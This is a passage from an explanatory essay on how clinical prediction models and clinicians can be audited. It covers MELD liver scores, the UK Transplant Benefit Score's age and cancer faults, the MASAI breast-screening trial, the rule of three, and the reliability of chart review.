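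Someone who knew how muscle affects creatinine could have predicted this from the formula. The evidence that it mattered came from comparing outcomes for women and men on the waiting list. Once people knew of the gap, the cause was easy to find because the formula had only three inputs.

The United States adopted a revised score, MELD 3.0, in July 2023:

MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine) + 6

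The terms for sex and for albumin, a protein that the liver makes, are new. The weights have changed, two pairs of inputs now interact, and the cap on creatinine has dropped from 4.0 to 3.0.

A hypothetical woman has a bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.5, and the German women's creatinine of 0.94. Her sodium (137) and albumin (3.5) are normal, so those terms are zero. The German study's correction for sex raises 0.94 to 1.19, so she can be compared with a man whose creatinine is 1.19 and whose other results are the same.

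| | Woman, creatinine 0.94 | Man, creatinine 1.19 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MELD | 15.1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| MELD 3.0 | 16.0 | 16.6 | 0.6 |

The new score closes about two-thirds of the gap for this pair. It cannot be exact for everyone because it adds the same 1.33 points for a muscular woman as for a frail one.

The first assessments were encouraging. *Validation of MELD3.0* reports that the new score correctly reclassified 15% of women and 4% of men, and *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* cites an estimate of at least 20 fewer deaths a year on the American waiting list. Later results look worse. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* compared patients before and after the change and found that 180-day survival on the list had fallen for both sexes, with no gain for women. Other things may have changed between the two periods, so this does not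 prove that the formula failed, but nobody could have learned whether it would help by reading the formula.

### The UK's Transplant Benefit Score

In 2018 Britain began offering most livers donated after brain-stem death to the patient on a national list who stood to gain the most, as measured by the Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, defines the score as a patient's estimated five-year survival with the liver on offer minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

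The models behind the score are standard regressions, and outsiders could access them. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team built a web calculator that calculates the score for any patient. Harrison also co-wrote *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (2023), a letter in *The Lancet*, with Attia, Rowe and others.

In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues recount the team's finding that the score gave a patient with liver cancer a longer expected survival without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. The patient with cancer therefore seemed to need the liver less. In the first three years of the scheme, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, the score rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer.

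A reader of the formula would have looked for a cancer term with the wrong sign and found none, because patients with and without cancer had separate sets of equations, each fitted to its own group. The two sets also started from different typical patients. According to an NHS Blood and Transplant paper, the non-cancer model started from a 51-year-old man with a bilirubin of 62 µmol/L, and the cancer model started from a 57-year-old man with a bilirubin of 22 µmol/L, whose liver was working much better.

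An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose the non-cancer model expects a patient with a bilirubin of 62 to live for 2.5 of the next five years without a transplant. The cancer model starts from its healthier typical patient, at 3.5 years, and subtracts half a year for the same bilirubin, leaving 3.0. Both models correctly treat high bilirubin as a bad sign, yet the patient with cancer is expected to live half a year longer without a transplant. If both patients would live for 4.5 of the five years with a transplant, it adds 2.0 years for the patient without cancer and 1.5 for the patient with cancer, who therefore ranks lower. Narayanan and colleagues think the fault lasted because it shows up only when someone runs patients through both models and compares the results.

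Some people dispute that the output was absurd. A reader's comment beneath their essay cites a reply in *The Lancet* by Raj and others, who point out that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. The first point could justify predicting that some patients will survive longer on the waiting list. The second concerns survival after the transplant, which is the other half of the score.

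#### Age and the five-year limit

Another problem with the score was visible in its stated objective. The score counts only the next five years, so a 30-year-old who might gain four decades gets credit for at most five years. Younger patients are also more likely to survive five years without a transplant, so their calculated benefit is smaller. The developers chose five years because they lacked data from longer follow-up.

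A patient group pointed this out through official channels in 2015, three years before the scheme began. So people with a reason to look for the fault did find it by reading the objective, but the developers kept the limit. Narayanan and colleagues note that even in a 2024 paper, the developers discuss the limit without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

The severity of the effect is still disputed. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years. That disproves his claim as stated, but does not show that young patients get a fair share. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2024 *Lancet* study that confirmed a severe bias against young patients, but they also accept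 that the scheme saves more lives than the regional system it replaced.

This example supports openness more than it supports reading as a way to audit. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient whose doctors did not know how the score worked, discovered the age effect by entering inputs into Harrison's calculator, much as an auditor would test an opaque model. Rudin could fairly answer that a model with 28 inputs spread over several equations is not readable, but her argument would then cover only quite small models. MELD is small by any standard, and it had a fault that reading did not reveal for years.

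#### What the authority has done

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score on 4 October 2022, five months before the *Lancet* letter appeared. Narayanan and colleagues describe this update as correcting the bias against patients with cancer. According to an NHS Blood and Transplant monitoring report, the organisation also set the term for being a hospital inpatient to zero on 23 May 2023. That change, made in a system already in use, is the kind of edit Caruana and colleagues recommend.

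The age problem has taken longer. In 2025 a committee reviewed the whole scheme, and its draft report recommended that the score stop using age as an unadjusted variable. It also recommended a simpler design, a public calculator and a right of appeal for patients. These details come from *NLOS*, a response by PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often begins in a patient's twenties or thirties. The charity welcomed the plans but complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked the authority to have the calculation peer reviewed and to share it openly, so they evidently did not yet consider it transparent.

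At the end of 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the changes. Rowe had co-written the *Lancet* letter. In July 2026 the authority's *National Liver Offering Scheme* page still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the way it matches livers to patients.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

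If readable models were as accurate as opaque ones, a hospital would have little reason to accept an opaque one, even though reading a model has limits. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least as a general rule. Her claim is strongest for *tabular data*, which are records where each column has a plain meaning, such as age or blood pressure. Caruana and colleagues compared five methods on their two problems. The figures are AUCs. The last two methods combine so many decision trees that nobody can follow the resulting model.

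| Method | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs did best on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The larger gap is between logistic regression and the rest. In the 1990s project, which used a different set of pneumonia records, a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. A hospital that insists on the simplest readable model may therefore lose a meaningful amount of accuracy, but it may lose almost none if it accepts a set of curves instead. However, the additive model that came so close on readmission has thousands of terms.

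Rudin adds that reading a model can improve it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The large gains came from understanding the results and from finding and correcting errors in the data. Caruana and colleagues also found a problem in their data by reading a pneumonia model. Its graph for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. No patient had a recorded value in that range, because the records put a zero for anyone whose heart rate seemed normal.

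Liver allocation provides a more recent comparison. *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* reports a C statistic of 0.869 for MELD 3.0 in predicting death within three months, against 0.862 for MELD-Na, so the added terms improved overall accuracy only slightly and mattered mainly for women. Minutes from OPTN (2022), the American transplant network, show that a committee considered OPOM, a machine-learned alternative that uses decision trees instead of an explicit formula. Its developers presented evidence on accuracy and on inequity between the sexes. The United States adopted MELD 3.0 the following summer.

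Commercial interest may also explain why readable models are less common than these figures suggest. Rudin reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS does, but a company cannot easily charge for rules that anyone can copy.

Images are different because a program that reads X-rays takes in the brightness of individual dots, and a curve showing how fracture risk varies with the brightness of one dot would be useless to a doctor. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved accuracy on images and that readability is much harder to define for them. She believes that designers can still build in some forms of readability without losing accuracy, for example by having the program compare parts of a new image with stored examples. A radiologist could then check whether the matched examples look alike. But the program would still measure similarity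 using learned numbers that the radiologist could not read.

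## The view that test results suffice, and its critics

A hospital that wants a program to read X-rays will usually have to accept one whose rule nobody can interpret. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that this need not matter, because doctors have long used treatments they could not explain, and evidence that a treatment works is what justifies it. He wants hospitals to treat learned models the same way, testing each one for a stated purpose and using it only for that purpose.

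Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, disagree with London but repeat his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. For half a century they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

London also thinks that plausible explanations have often been wrong in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to prevent it, but they developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although there was usually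 a plausible explanation of why each would work. If plausible explanations fail this often, a doctor who finds a model's reasoning plausible has learned little about whether the model is right.

London concludes that giving up accuracy for readability is dangerous. If one program finds 80% of cancers and a more readable one finds 75%, the readable program misses 50 more of every 1,000 cancers. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some benefit offsets such losses. Patients may agree, since Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which citizens' juries were less inclined to put explanations ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields. But London's argument applies only where the readable model is less accurate. The readable model was not less accurate on Caruana's pneumonia records, so the argument is strongest for images.

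### Testing for a stated purpose

London agrees with Caruana that the pneumonia model was right about patients' risk under the usual care, but he draws a different lesson from the asthma case. He blames the untested purpose, which was deciding whom to send home, and thinks the same fault could have arisen with a model that anyone could read. A hospital could use the pneumonia model to find patients who do badly despite the usual care and might need more of it. But the model had no information about what happens to patients who are sent home, so under London's rule no hospital could use it for that decision.

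Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the danger, because the asthmatic patients in those records would also have had intensive care and survived. A trial in which doctors sent home the patients the model rated low-risk would have exposed it, but only by leaving some asthmatic patients without the treatment they needed. Caruana's team found the pattern by looking at a graph, which put no patients at risk.

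Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that developers can use explanations to discard an implausible model before a trial. They accept that explanations cannot replace trials and call the choice between the two a false dichotomy. London's argument shows that an explanation is not enough to justify using a model, but it leaves open whether explanations can help decide which models to test.

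### Doubts about current explanations

In 2021, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, with Oakden-Rayner and Beam, reached a conclusion close to London's. London doubts that doctors need explanations, whereas Ghassemi and her colleagues argued that the available explanations do not work as intended and that rigorous validation protects patients better. One of their reasons, according to Cinà and colleagues, is that explanations can help to describe how a model works in general but not to judge its output for one patient. A doctor often cannot tell whether an individual explanation makes sense and falls back on intuition.

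Cinà and colleagues reply that this argument applies mainly to images. If a model highlights a kidney on a scan, nobody knows whether it is responding to the kidney or to something else in the same place. If it highlights a patient's blood glucose, the doctor at least knows what glucose is. The objection is fair, but a doctor who understands the input may still be wrong about what the model does with it.

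Explanations may also make doctors less careful. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of Ghassemi's 2020 talk, describes an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see the model's formula. In Ghassemi's own research, experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from a computer, but the advice influenced their decisions just as much. She wants doctors to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like the one in front of them. She would still give explanations to auditors, who can use them to look for bias.

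### From accuracy to patients' health

Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate model does not necessarily benefit patients. A doctor has to act on the model's output, and experts often reject good advice from a program, especially one they find opaque. A slightly less accurate model that doctors understand might therefore help more patients. This is possible, but it is a prediction about how doctors will behave and needs testing as much as any claim about accuracy. London also asks for trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients, so on this point the two sides differ mainly in what they expect the trials to find.

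Few models have had such trials. *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which London co-wrote, notes that the American regulator approved a large share of medical AI systems based only on retrospective tests, which use existing data. The paper also cites reviews showing that two-fifths of the systems that did reach clinical trials did no better than standard care.

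Even a careful test of accuracy may not show whether patients benefit. IDx-DR is a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Its developers set the minimum sensitivity (75%) and specificity (77.5%) in advance and compared its results with the majority view of three expert readers who had not seen those results. McCradden and colleagues point out that the study did not follow patients to see whether earlier detection slowed the disease or got them to a specialist sooner. Good detection does not guarantee either. Earlier computer aids for cancer screening found abnormalities reliably, but many were harmless, and finding them could lead to anxiety and needless tests.

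### A randomised trial in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial comes much closer to what London asks for. Its final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women who came for screening to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard practice. In the other group, a program marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it.

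The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. The researchers first wanted to know whether the new arrangement was safe, so they designed a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. In this trial, the margin was a 20% higher rate of interval cancers.

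| | With the program | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers classed as large (T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate with the program was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just inside the limit of 1.20, so the new arrangement passed. The interval also includes 1, so the results are compatible with no difference. The full title of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes the phrase "fewer missed cancer cases". There were fewer, 82 against 93, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

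The evidence is better on two other points. The radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University, and the rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught. From the figures in the table, screening caught about 338 cancers with the program and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Some may never have harmed the woman, in which case her treatment was unnecessary. Interval cancers are also a stand-in for deaths from breast cancer, which these results do not include.

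At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it provides no evidence for letting the program read alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments about explainability, similarly finds a compelling case against letting opaque programs act on their own, but not against every medical program that lacks an explanation.

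Despite these limits, MASAI is far stronger evidence than the non-randomised study of the TREWS sepsis alarm. Random assignment makes the two groups of women alike except for chance differences, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to how the program was used without understanding the program itself.

The trial can establish much less about small groups. The gain in sensitivity held across ages and breast densities, but these are broad categories. About 53,000 women were in the group with the program, so a rarer kind of patient making up 1.5% of them would number about 800. At the average rate, roughly one of those 800 would have an interval cancer. If the program doubled their risk, two or three would, and the researchers could not distinguish that from chance.

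### What a clean test record rules out

London's critics can accept all of MASAI's results and still object that testing can reveal a model's failures but cannot certify the model, because a test that finds no failures only limits how common they can be.

The limit is easy to derive. Suppose that a model fails on a fraction p of patients, and an auditor tests n patients drawn at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at the usual 95% confidence level, set this chance to 5%:

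(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The auditor needs 30,000 patients without a failure to bring the limit down to one in 10,000. If a single failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

With 20,000 test patients and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for the whole population is 0.015%, or three patients in 20,000. However, failures may not be spread evenly across patients. A group that makes up 1.5% of patients has 300 members in the test, so its limit is 1%. In the hospital group with 200,000 encounters in half a year, about 3,000 would involve patients from that 1.5%, and 30 of those encounters could end in a serious failure without contradicting the test.

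An auditor who suspects that failures are more common in a particular group can recruit more of its members. Testing 3,000 of them without a failure would lower the upper limit on the group's failure rate to 0.1%. Reaching 3,000 by random sampling would take 200,000 patients. An auditor can do this only for groups that someone has thought of. When many groups are tested, some may also show no failures by chance. If a model had a 1% failure rate in each of 100 groups and the auditor tested 300 patients from each, about five of the groups would show no failures.

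The auditor also cannot test every kind of patient. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have over a million possible combinations, so 20,000 patients cover less than 2% of them even if no two are alike. Thirty inputs have more than a billion. Most of these combinations will never occur in a hospital patient, and auditors reasonably assume that a model that handles one patient well will handle similar patients well. But a learned model may treat patients differently when a doctor would consider them alike, and the auditor cannot know in advance where it does so. These are limits on finding accidental faults, and a fault that someone has hidden on purpose can escape any efficient inspection.

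The rule also applies only where a single case can count as a failure, as a missed fracture does. For predicted risks, the auditor has to compare averages, and small groups give unreliable averages.

### When a proof is possible

A *formal proof* covers every possible input, so it avoids the limits of sampling. It requires a model small enough to analyse and an exact *specification*, a written statement of what the output must be for given inputs.

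MELD 3.0, the American liver score, is small enough to analyse by hand. Take the specification that a rise in bilirubin must never lower a patient's score if everything else stays the same. Bilirubin appears in two terms of the formula, which together come to

[4.56 − 0.24 (137 − sodium)] × ln(bilirubin)

The score counts any sodium below 125 as 125 and any above 137 as 137. The part in square brackets is therefore smallest when sodium is 125, where it equals 4.56 − 0.24 × 12 = 1.68. Since that is positive, a higher bilirubin can never lower the score. The proof holds for every patient, including those with combinations of results that no hospital has seen.

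Computers can carry out longer proofs of the same kind. A program can work through the combinations of branches in a set of decision trees. In a common type of neural network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, so twenty units allow more than a million patterns. Software can often rule out many patterns at once, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of units. Proofs about the large networks that read images therefore usually cover only narrow properties.

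The other problem, which faster computers would not solve, is that nobody can write the specification for most clinical tasks. An auditor can state exactly that brightening every dot of a mammogram by 1% must not change the verdict, but nobody can state exactly which patterns of dots are cancer. Anyone who could would not need to train a model, because they could use that statement to detect cancer directly.

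Sepsis has a written definition, but a proof still cannot establish that a sepsis alarm is accurate. The alarm is supposed to predict whether a patient will meet the definition later, and its inputs do not include the answer. A proof can establish what the model will output for those inputs, but only observation can show what then happens to the patient.

It is easy to prove that the original MELD liver score never lowers a patient's priority when their blood tests worsen, yet the score put women at a disadvantage. To rule that out by proof, its makers would have needed a specification such as "equally ill patients receive equal scores" and an exact way to calculate how ill someone is from the three blood tests, which do not contain enough information for that.

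### How far the comparison with drugs holds

London could reply that nobody certifies drugs in this sense either. If 3,000 people take a new drug in trials and none has a particular severe reaction, then by the rule of three the reaction could still occur in as many as one patient in 1,000. Regulators approve such drugs if the expected benefit is large enough, and doctors report harms that appear later. Refusing to use a model until someone has ruled out every serious fault would hold it to a stricter standard than almost anything else in medicine, and patients would lose whatever good it could do.

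A drug helps only at the right dose, on the right schedule and in the right patients, and much of early clinical research consists of finding these limits. McCradden and colleagues want developers to find the equivalent limits for a model. Besides the program, a developer would have to supply a defined purpose, the exact task, instructions for how staff should use the output, a minimum level of performance, results for different groups of patients, the conditions under which performance is likely to fall, and a plan for monitoring. The later trial would test the whole package, since the program alone cannot help a patient.

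This is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty, but drugs and models differ in ways that make past tests a weaker guide for models.

Old trials of aspirin still count because a tablet contains the same active molecule as it did a century ago. Medical models, however, are updated by their makers, and an update can change the output for any patient. Epic changed the training label for the second version of its sepsis alarm, so tests of the first version provide little evidence about the second. The same applies in principle to small updates, because 20,000 patients without a failure are evidence only about the version tested. The MASAI trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022, and its final results appeared in January 2026. If the supplier changed the program in those three years, hospitals that buy it now are relying on a trial of an earlier version.

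Models are also easier to retest than drugs. A developer can run an updated model on the old test cases overnight, but a drug company cannot do the same with a new molecule and its old trial participants. Rerunning the cases is worth doing after every update, though it checks only the model's outputs, not how doctors respond to them. The cases also become less useful with repeated use, because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same test will eventually fit it to that test.

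The other difference is that a drug acts on the body directly, even though patients vary in how they respond, while a model receives only what the local record system supplies. In Caruana's pneumonia records, normal heart rates were entered as zeros. A hospital that entered the real numbers would be sending the same model different inputs for the same patient. Researchers have often found that models perform worse after a move to another hospital. The rule of three does not cover this case, since it assumes that future patients come from the same population as those in the test and have the same kind of records.

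Drug trials have a milder form of this problem. Cinà and colleagues point out that trials often enrol unrepresentative patients and soon become outdated, and London himself notes that patients in the clinic often differ from those in trials. Cinà and colleagues also question whether drugs are the right comparison. Only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because it can fail in ways its operator must understand and control. They think a medical model needs similar supervision, since it may treat some groups unfairly, rely on accidental patterns in its data or become unreliable when its inputs change.

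London's proposals partly address these concerns. He wants developers to test models on several datasets from different settings, and hospitals to keep checking accuracy as conditions change. McCradden and colleagues also want monitoring to cover updates and changes in the clinic. The main obstacle to doing this to the standard of the MASAI trial is the time and resources it would take. That trial needed nearly 106,000 women and almost five years from first enrolment to final results, and no supplier could repeat it for each new version and hospital. Most hospitals will have to rely on a trial of an earlier version somewhere else, a smaller local test, and whatever their monitoring picks up after patients have begun to depend on the model.

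## How well clinicians can be audited

When a hospital doesn't use a model, its clinicians make the decision, and few clinicians have had their judgement tested in a trial. Instead, colleagues review their notes, statisticians measure their patients' outcomes, and psychologists give them written cases and fit formulas to the answers. Mullainathan's claim that models are easier to audit depends partly on how well these methods work.

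### Chart review by colleagues

In a *chart review*, a doctor reads a patient's record afterwards and judges whether the care was good, or whether better care would have prevented a death. Reviewers often disagree about the same record. The usual measure of their agreement is *kappa*, which allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each call 10 of 100 deaths preventable. If both picked at random, they would agree on about 82 of the 100, mostly deaths that neither picked. If they actually agree on 88, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Despite agreeing on 88% of cases, they agree on only four of the ten deaths that each calls preventable.

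Real reviewers are about this reliable. *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* cites a 1992 meta-analysis by Goldman with an average weighted kappa of 0.31 (weighting gives partial credit for near misses) and a review by Lilford and colleagues in which kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.70. *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2019) covers 23 studies, with values from 0.10 to 0.50 for whether a death was preventable. In one of those studies, Hayward and Hofer collected 383 reviews of 111 deaths at American veterans' hospitals, and the reliability of a single review was 0.34.

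Choosing better reviewers may not improve agreement much. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 physicians rated the same 319 cases, with an overall kappa of 0.28. Some pairs agreed fairly well (0.62) and others slightly less than expected by chance (−0.07). Neither years of experience nor previous work as a reviewer explained the ratings.

The hard part seems to be judging what should have happened. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports that when a hospital committee reviewed the same records twice, agreement was good on whether care had harmed the patient but only fair on whether the harm could have been prevented. Reliability figures are also lower when preventable harm is rare. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* gives a reliability of only 0.14 for a single reviewer, but 80%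 of the ratings were zero on a scale of 0 to 100, so there was little variation for reviewers to agree about.

Reviewers are more consistent when medicine has clearer standards. Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004), in *Profiling Quality of Care*, compared reviews of several conditions and split the variation in ratings by its source. The *Profiling quality of care* figures were:

| Condition | Real differences between patients' records | Some reviewers being stricter than others | Unexplained |
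|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 46% | 9% | 44% |
| Diabetes | 46% | 18% | 36% |
| Chronic lung disease | 26% | 30% | 44% |
| Acute illness | 16% | 20% | 64% |

For decisions about acute illness, including those a sepsis alarm is meant to help with, less than a fifth of the variation reflected the care itself.

An auditor can improve reliability by averaging several independent reviews. If one review has reliability r, the average of n reviews has reliability

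n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If a single review has a reliability (r) of 0.35, averaging eight reviews raises it to 0.81 and averaging seventeen raises it to 0.90. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues likewise say a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of a single case before imposing sanctions or changing procedures. Few hospitals could spare that many doctors for one death. Having reviewers discuss the case takes fewer doctors, but the resulting agreement can mislead. Two reviewers who discuss a record agree much more with each other afterwards, but barely more with another pair who discussed it separately.

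The English study *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* shows how much work a careful review takes. Its 67 experienced doctors had a day of training, went only to hospitals with which they had no connection, and discussed every possibly avoidable death with an expert.

*Overestimating Outcome Rates* (Hayward, Heisler and colleagues, 2007) shows that unreliable reviews can also bias the totals. Suppose that 3% of deaths are preventable, and that a reviewer flags four-fifths of these but also 5% of the rest. Of 1,000 deaths, the reviewer flags 24 correctly and about 49 wrongly. The apparent rate is about 7%, more than twice the true rate, and a doctor whose case is flagged is probably blameless.

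These problems also arise in audits of models. When an auditor scores a model against an expert's verdict, the expert's unreliability affects the result, which is why the developers of the retinal program IDx-DR used the majority view of three readers. A model can be audited better than a clinician when the record contains a more reliable answer, such as a later fracture.

### Counting deaths and missed diagnoses

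Outcome statistics avoid the reviewers' disagreements, but a single doctor rarely has enough patients for them to be reliable. If an operation has a 2% death rate, an average surgeon who does 100 a year would average two deaths a year, but has about a one-in-seven chance of four or more in any given year. A surgeon with the same caseload whose true death rate is twice the average has nearly a one-in-four chance of two or fewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate, at the usual standard of evidence, an auditor would need about 400 operations, or four years of work. Over that time the surgeon may improve or change technique.

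The calculation also assumes that every surgeon's patients are equally ill. Auditors adjust for illness using what is in the record, but a surgeon who accepts difficult cases can look bad if the adjustment misses something. This problem is severe when most deaths have nothing to do with the quality of care. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found that estimates since 2008 mostly put the preventable share of hospital deaths between 3% and 6%. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patient deaths a year would have about one that was preventable. If a hospital with 1,000 deaths a year doubled its preventable deaths from 40 to 80, its total would rise by 4%, and chance alone commonly moves the total by about 3%. The researchers estimate that distinguishing hospitals reliably could take 200 to 300 chart reviews at each.

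Researchers have tried to find more informative outcomes. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* examines older Americans admitted to hospital as emergencies with one of ten dangerous conditions, and checks whether they had an emergency visit in the previous nine days at which a doctor might have missed the diagnosis. After allowing for how often people normally visit emergency departments, the rate of such visits was 3.2%. This rate is useful nationally, but a doctor who saw 50 such patients would have only one or two potential misses, and in some of those cases the disease may not yet have been detectable.

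Hospitals can also search their records automatically for signs of a missed diagnosis. Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, note that most of the cases these searches flag are not errors, so someone has to read the charts. They tested whether machine learning could do some of that reading. If a program is trained on reviewers' verdicts, its labels come from people who often disagree.

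### Written cases and judgement analysis

Giving every clinician the same written cases removes the differences between their patients. The auditor can choose rare conditions, change one detail at a time and decide the correct answer in advance. But the clinician knows that it is a test, is given the relevant facts and has no other patients waiting. A good answer therefore shows that the clinician knows what to do, but it is weaker evidence of how they treat patients on a busy shift.

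*Judgement analysis* gets more out of the same cases by looking for the rule behind the answers. An auditor might write 60 cases of possible infection in which fever, low blood pressure and age over 75 vary independently, and ask a doctor which patients to treat. The auditor then fits a logistic regression to the doctor's decisions:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × fever + b₂ × low blood pressure + b₃ × age over 75

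Here p is the probability that the doctor treats, and each fact counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Suppose the fitted weights are 1.5 for fever, 1.2 for blood pressure and 0.3 for age, which are 50%, 40% and 10% of the total. If the doctor said beforehand that the three mattered about equally, the auditor has found a gap between the rule the doctor reported and the rule that fits the decisions. The doctor may be sincere and unaware of the gap.

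Such a formula is about as close as anyone can get to writing down a clinician's rule, but it has the weakness that Rudin sees in explanations of opaque models. It imitates the doctor's decisions and may be wrong about how the doctor thinks. If a doctor worries about fever only in young patients, a formula that gives each fact a fixed weight and adds them up misdescribes that doctor's reasoning, even though it might predict most of the decisions. An auditor can test the formula's predictions on cases left out of the fit, but 60 yes-or-no answers are enough to estimate only a few weights. The method is even less reliable with real patients, because old age and low blood pressure often occur together, which makes it hard to weigh them separately, and the record omits some of what the doctor noticed.

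To judge whether a doctor's weights are right, an auditor also needs to know which patients turned out to be ill. Without that information, an auditor who finds that a doctor gives age 10% of the weight cannot tell whether age deserves more.

### Using a model to audit doctors

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) supplied a standard for judging doctors' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack. They built an algorithm to predict each patient's risk, then looked for patients whom doctors had tested despite a low predicted risk or left untested despite a high one. Because the doctors may have had information the algorithm lacked, the researchers used the patients' later health to distinguish mistakes from better-informed decisions.

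Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors tested many patients for heart attack who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit, and failed to test others who were predictably at high risk. They conclude that payment for tests cannot alone explain this pattern, because it would lead doctors to test too many patients across the board. Their evidence also suggests that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain.

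The evidence for needless testing is fairly direct, because tested patients have results. It is harder to show that doctors failed to test patients who needed it, because untested patients have no results to check. For example, an algorithm might give 100 untested patients a 15% risk each. The same records would be consistent with about 15 of them having a dangerous blockage, if the doctors knew nothing more than the algorithm, or with perhaps two, if the doctors could see that most of the patients had strained a muscle.

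Later deaths and heart attacks fill part of the gap, but a patient can die of something else, and a small heart attack may never enter the record. *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a set of slides by Obermeyer, treats the definition of the disease as a question about data. An algorithm has to predict some recorded variable, and the candidates include troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and a particular pattern on the heart tracing. A patient who had neither test has no value for either variable. Using a recorded variable in place of the disease is known as the proxy label problem, and it affects a model trained on the records as much as an audit of the doctors who made them.

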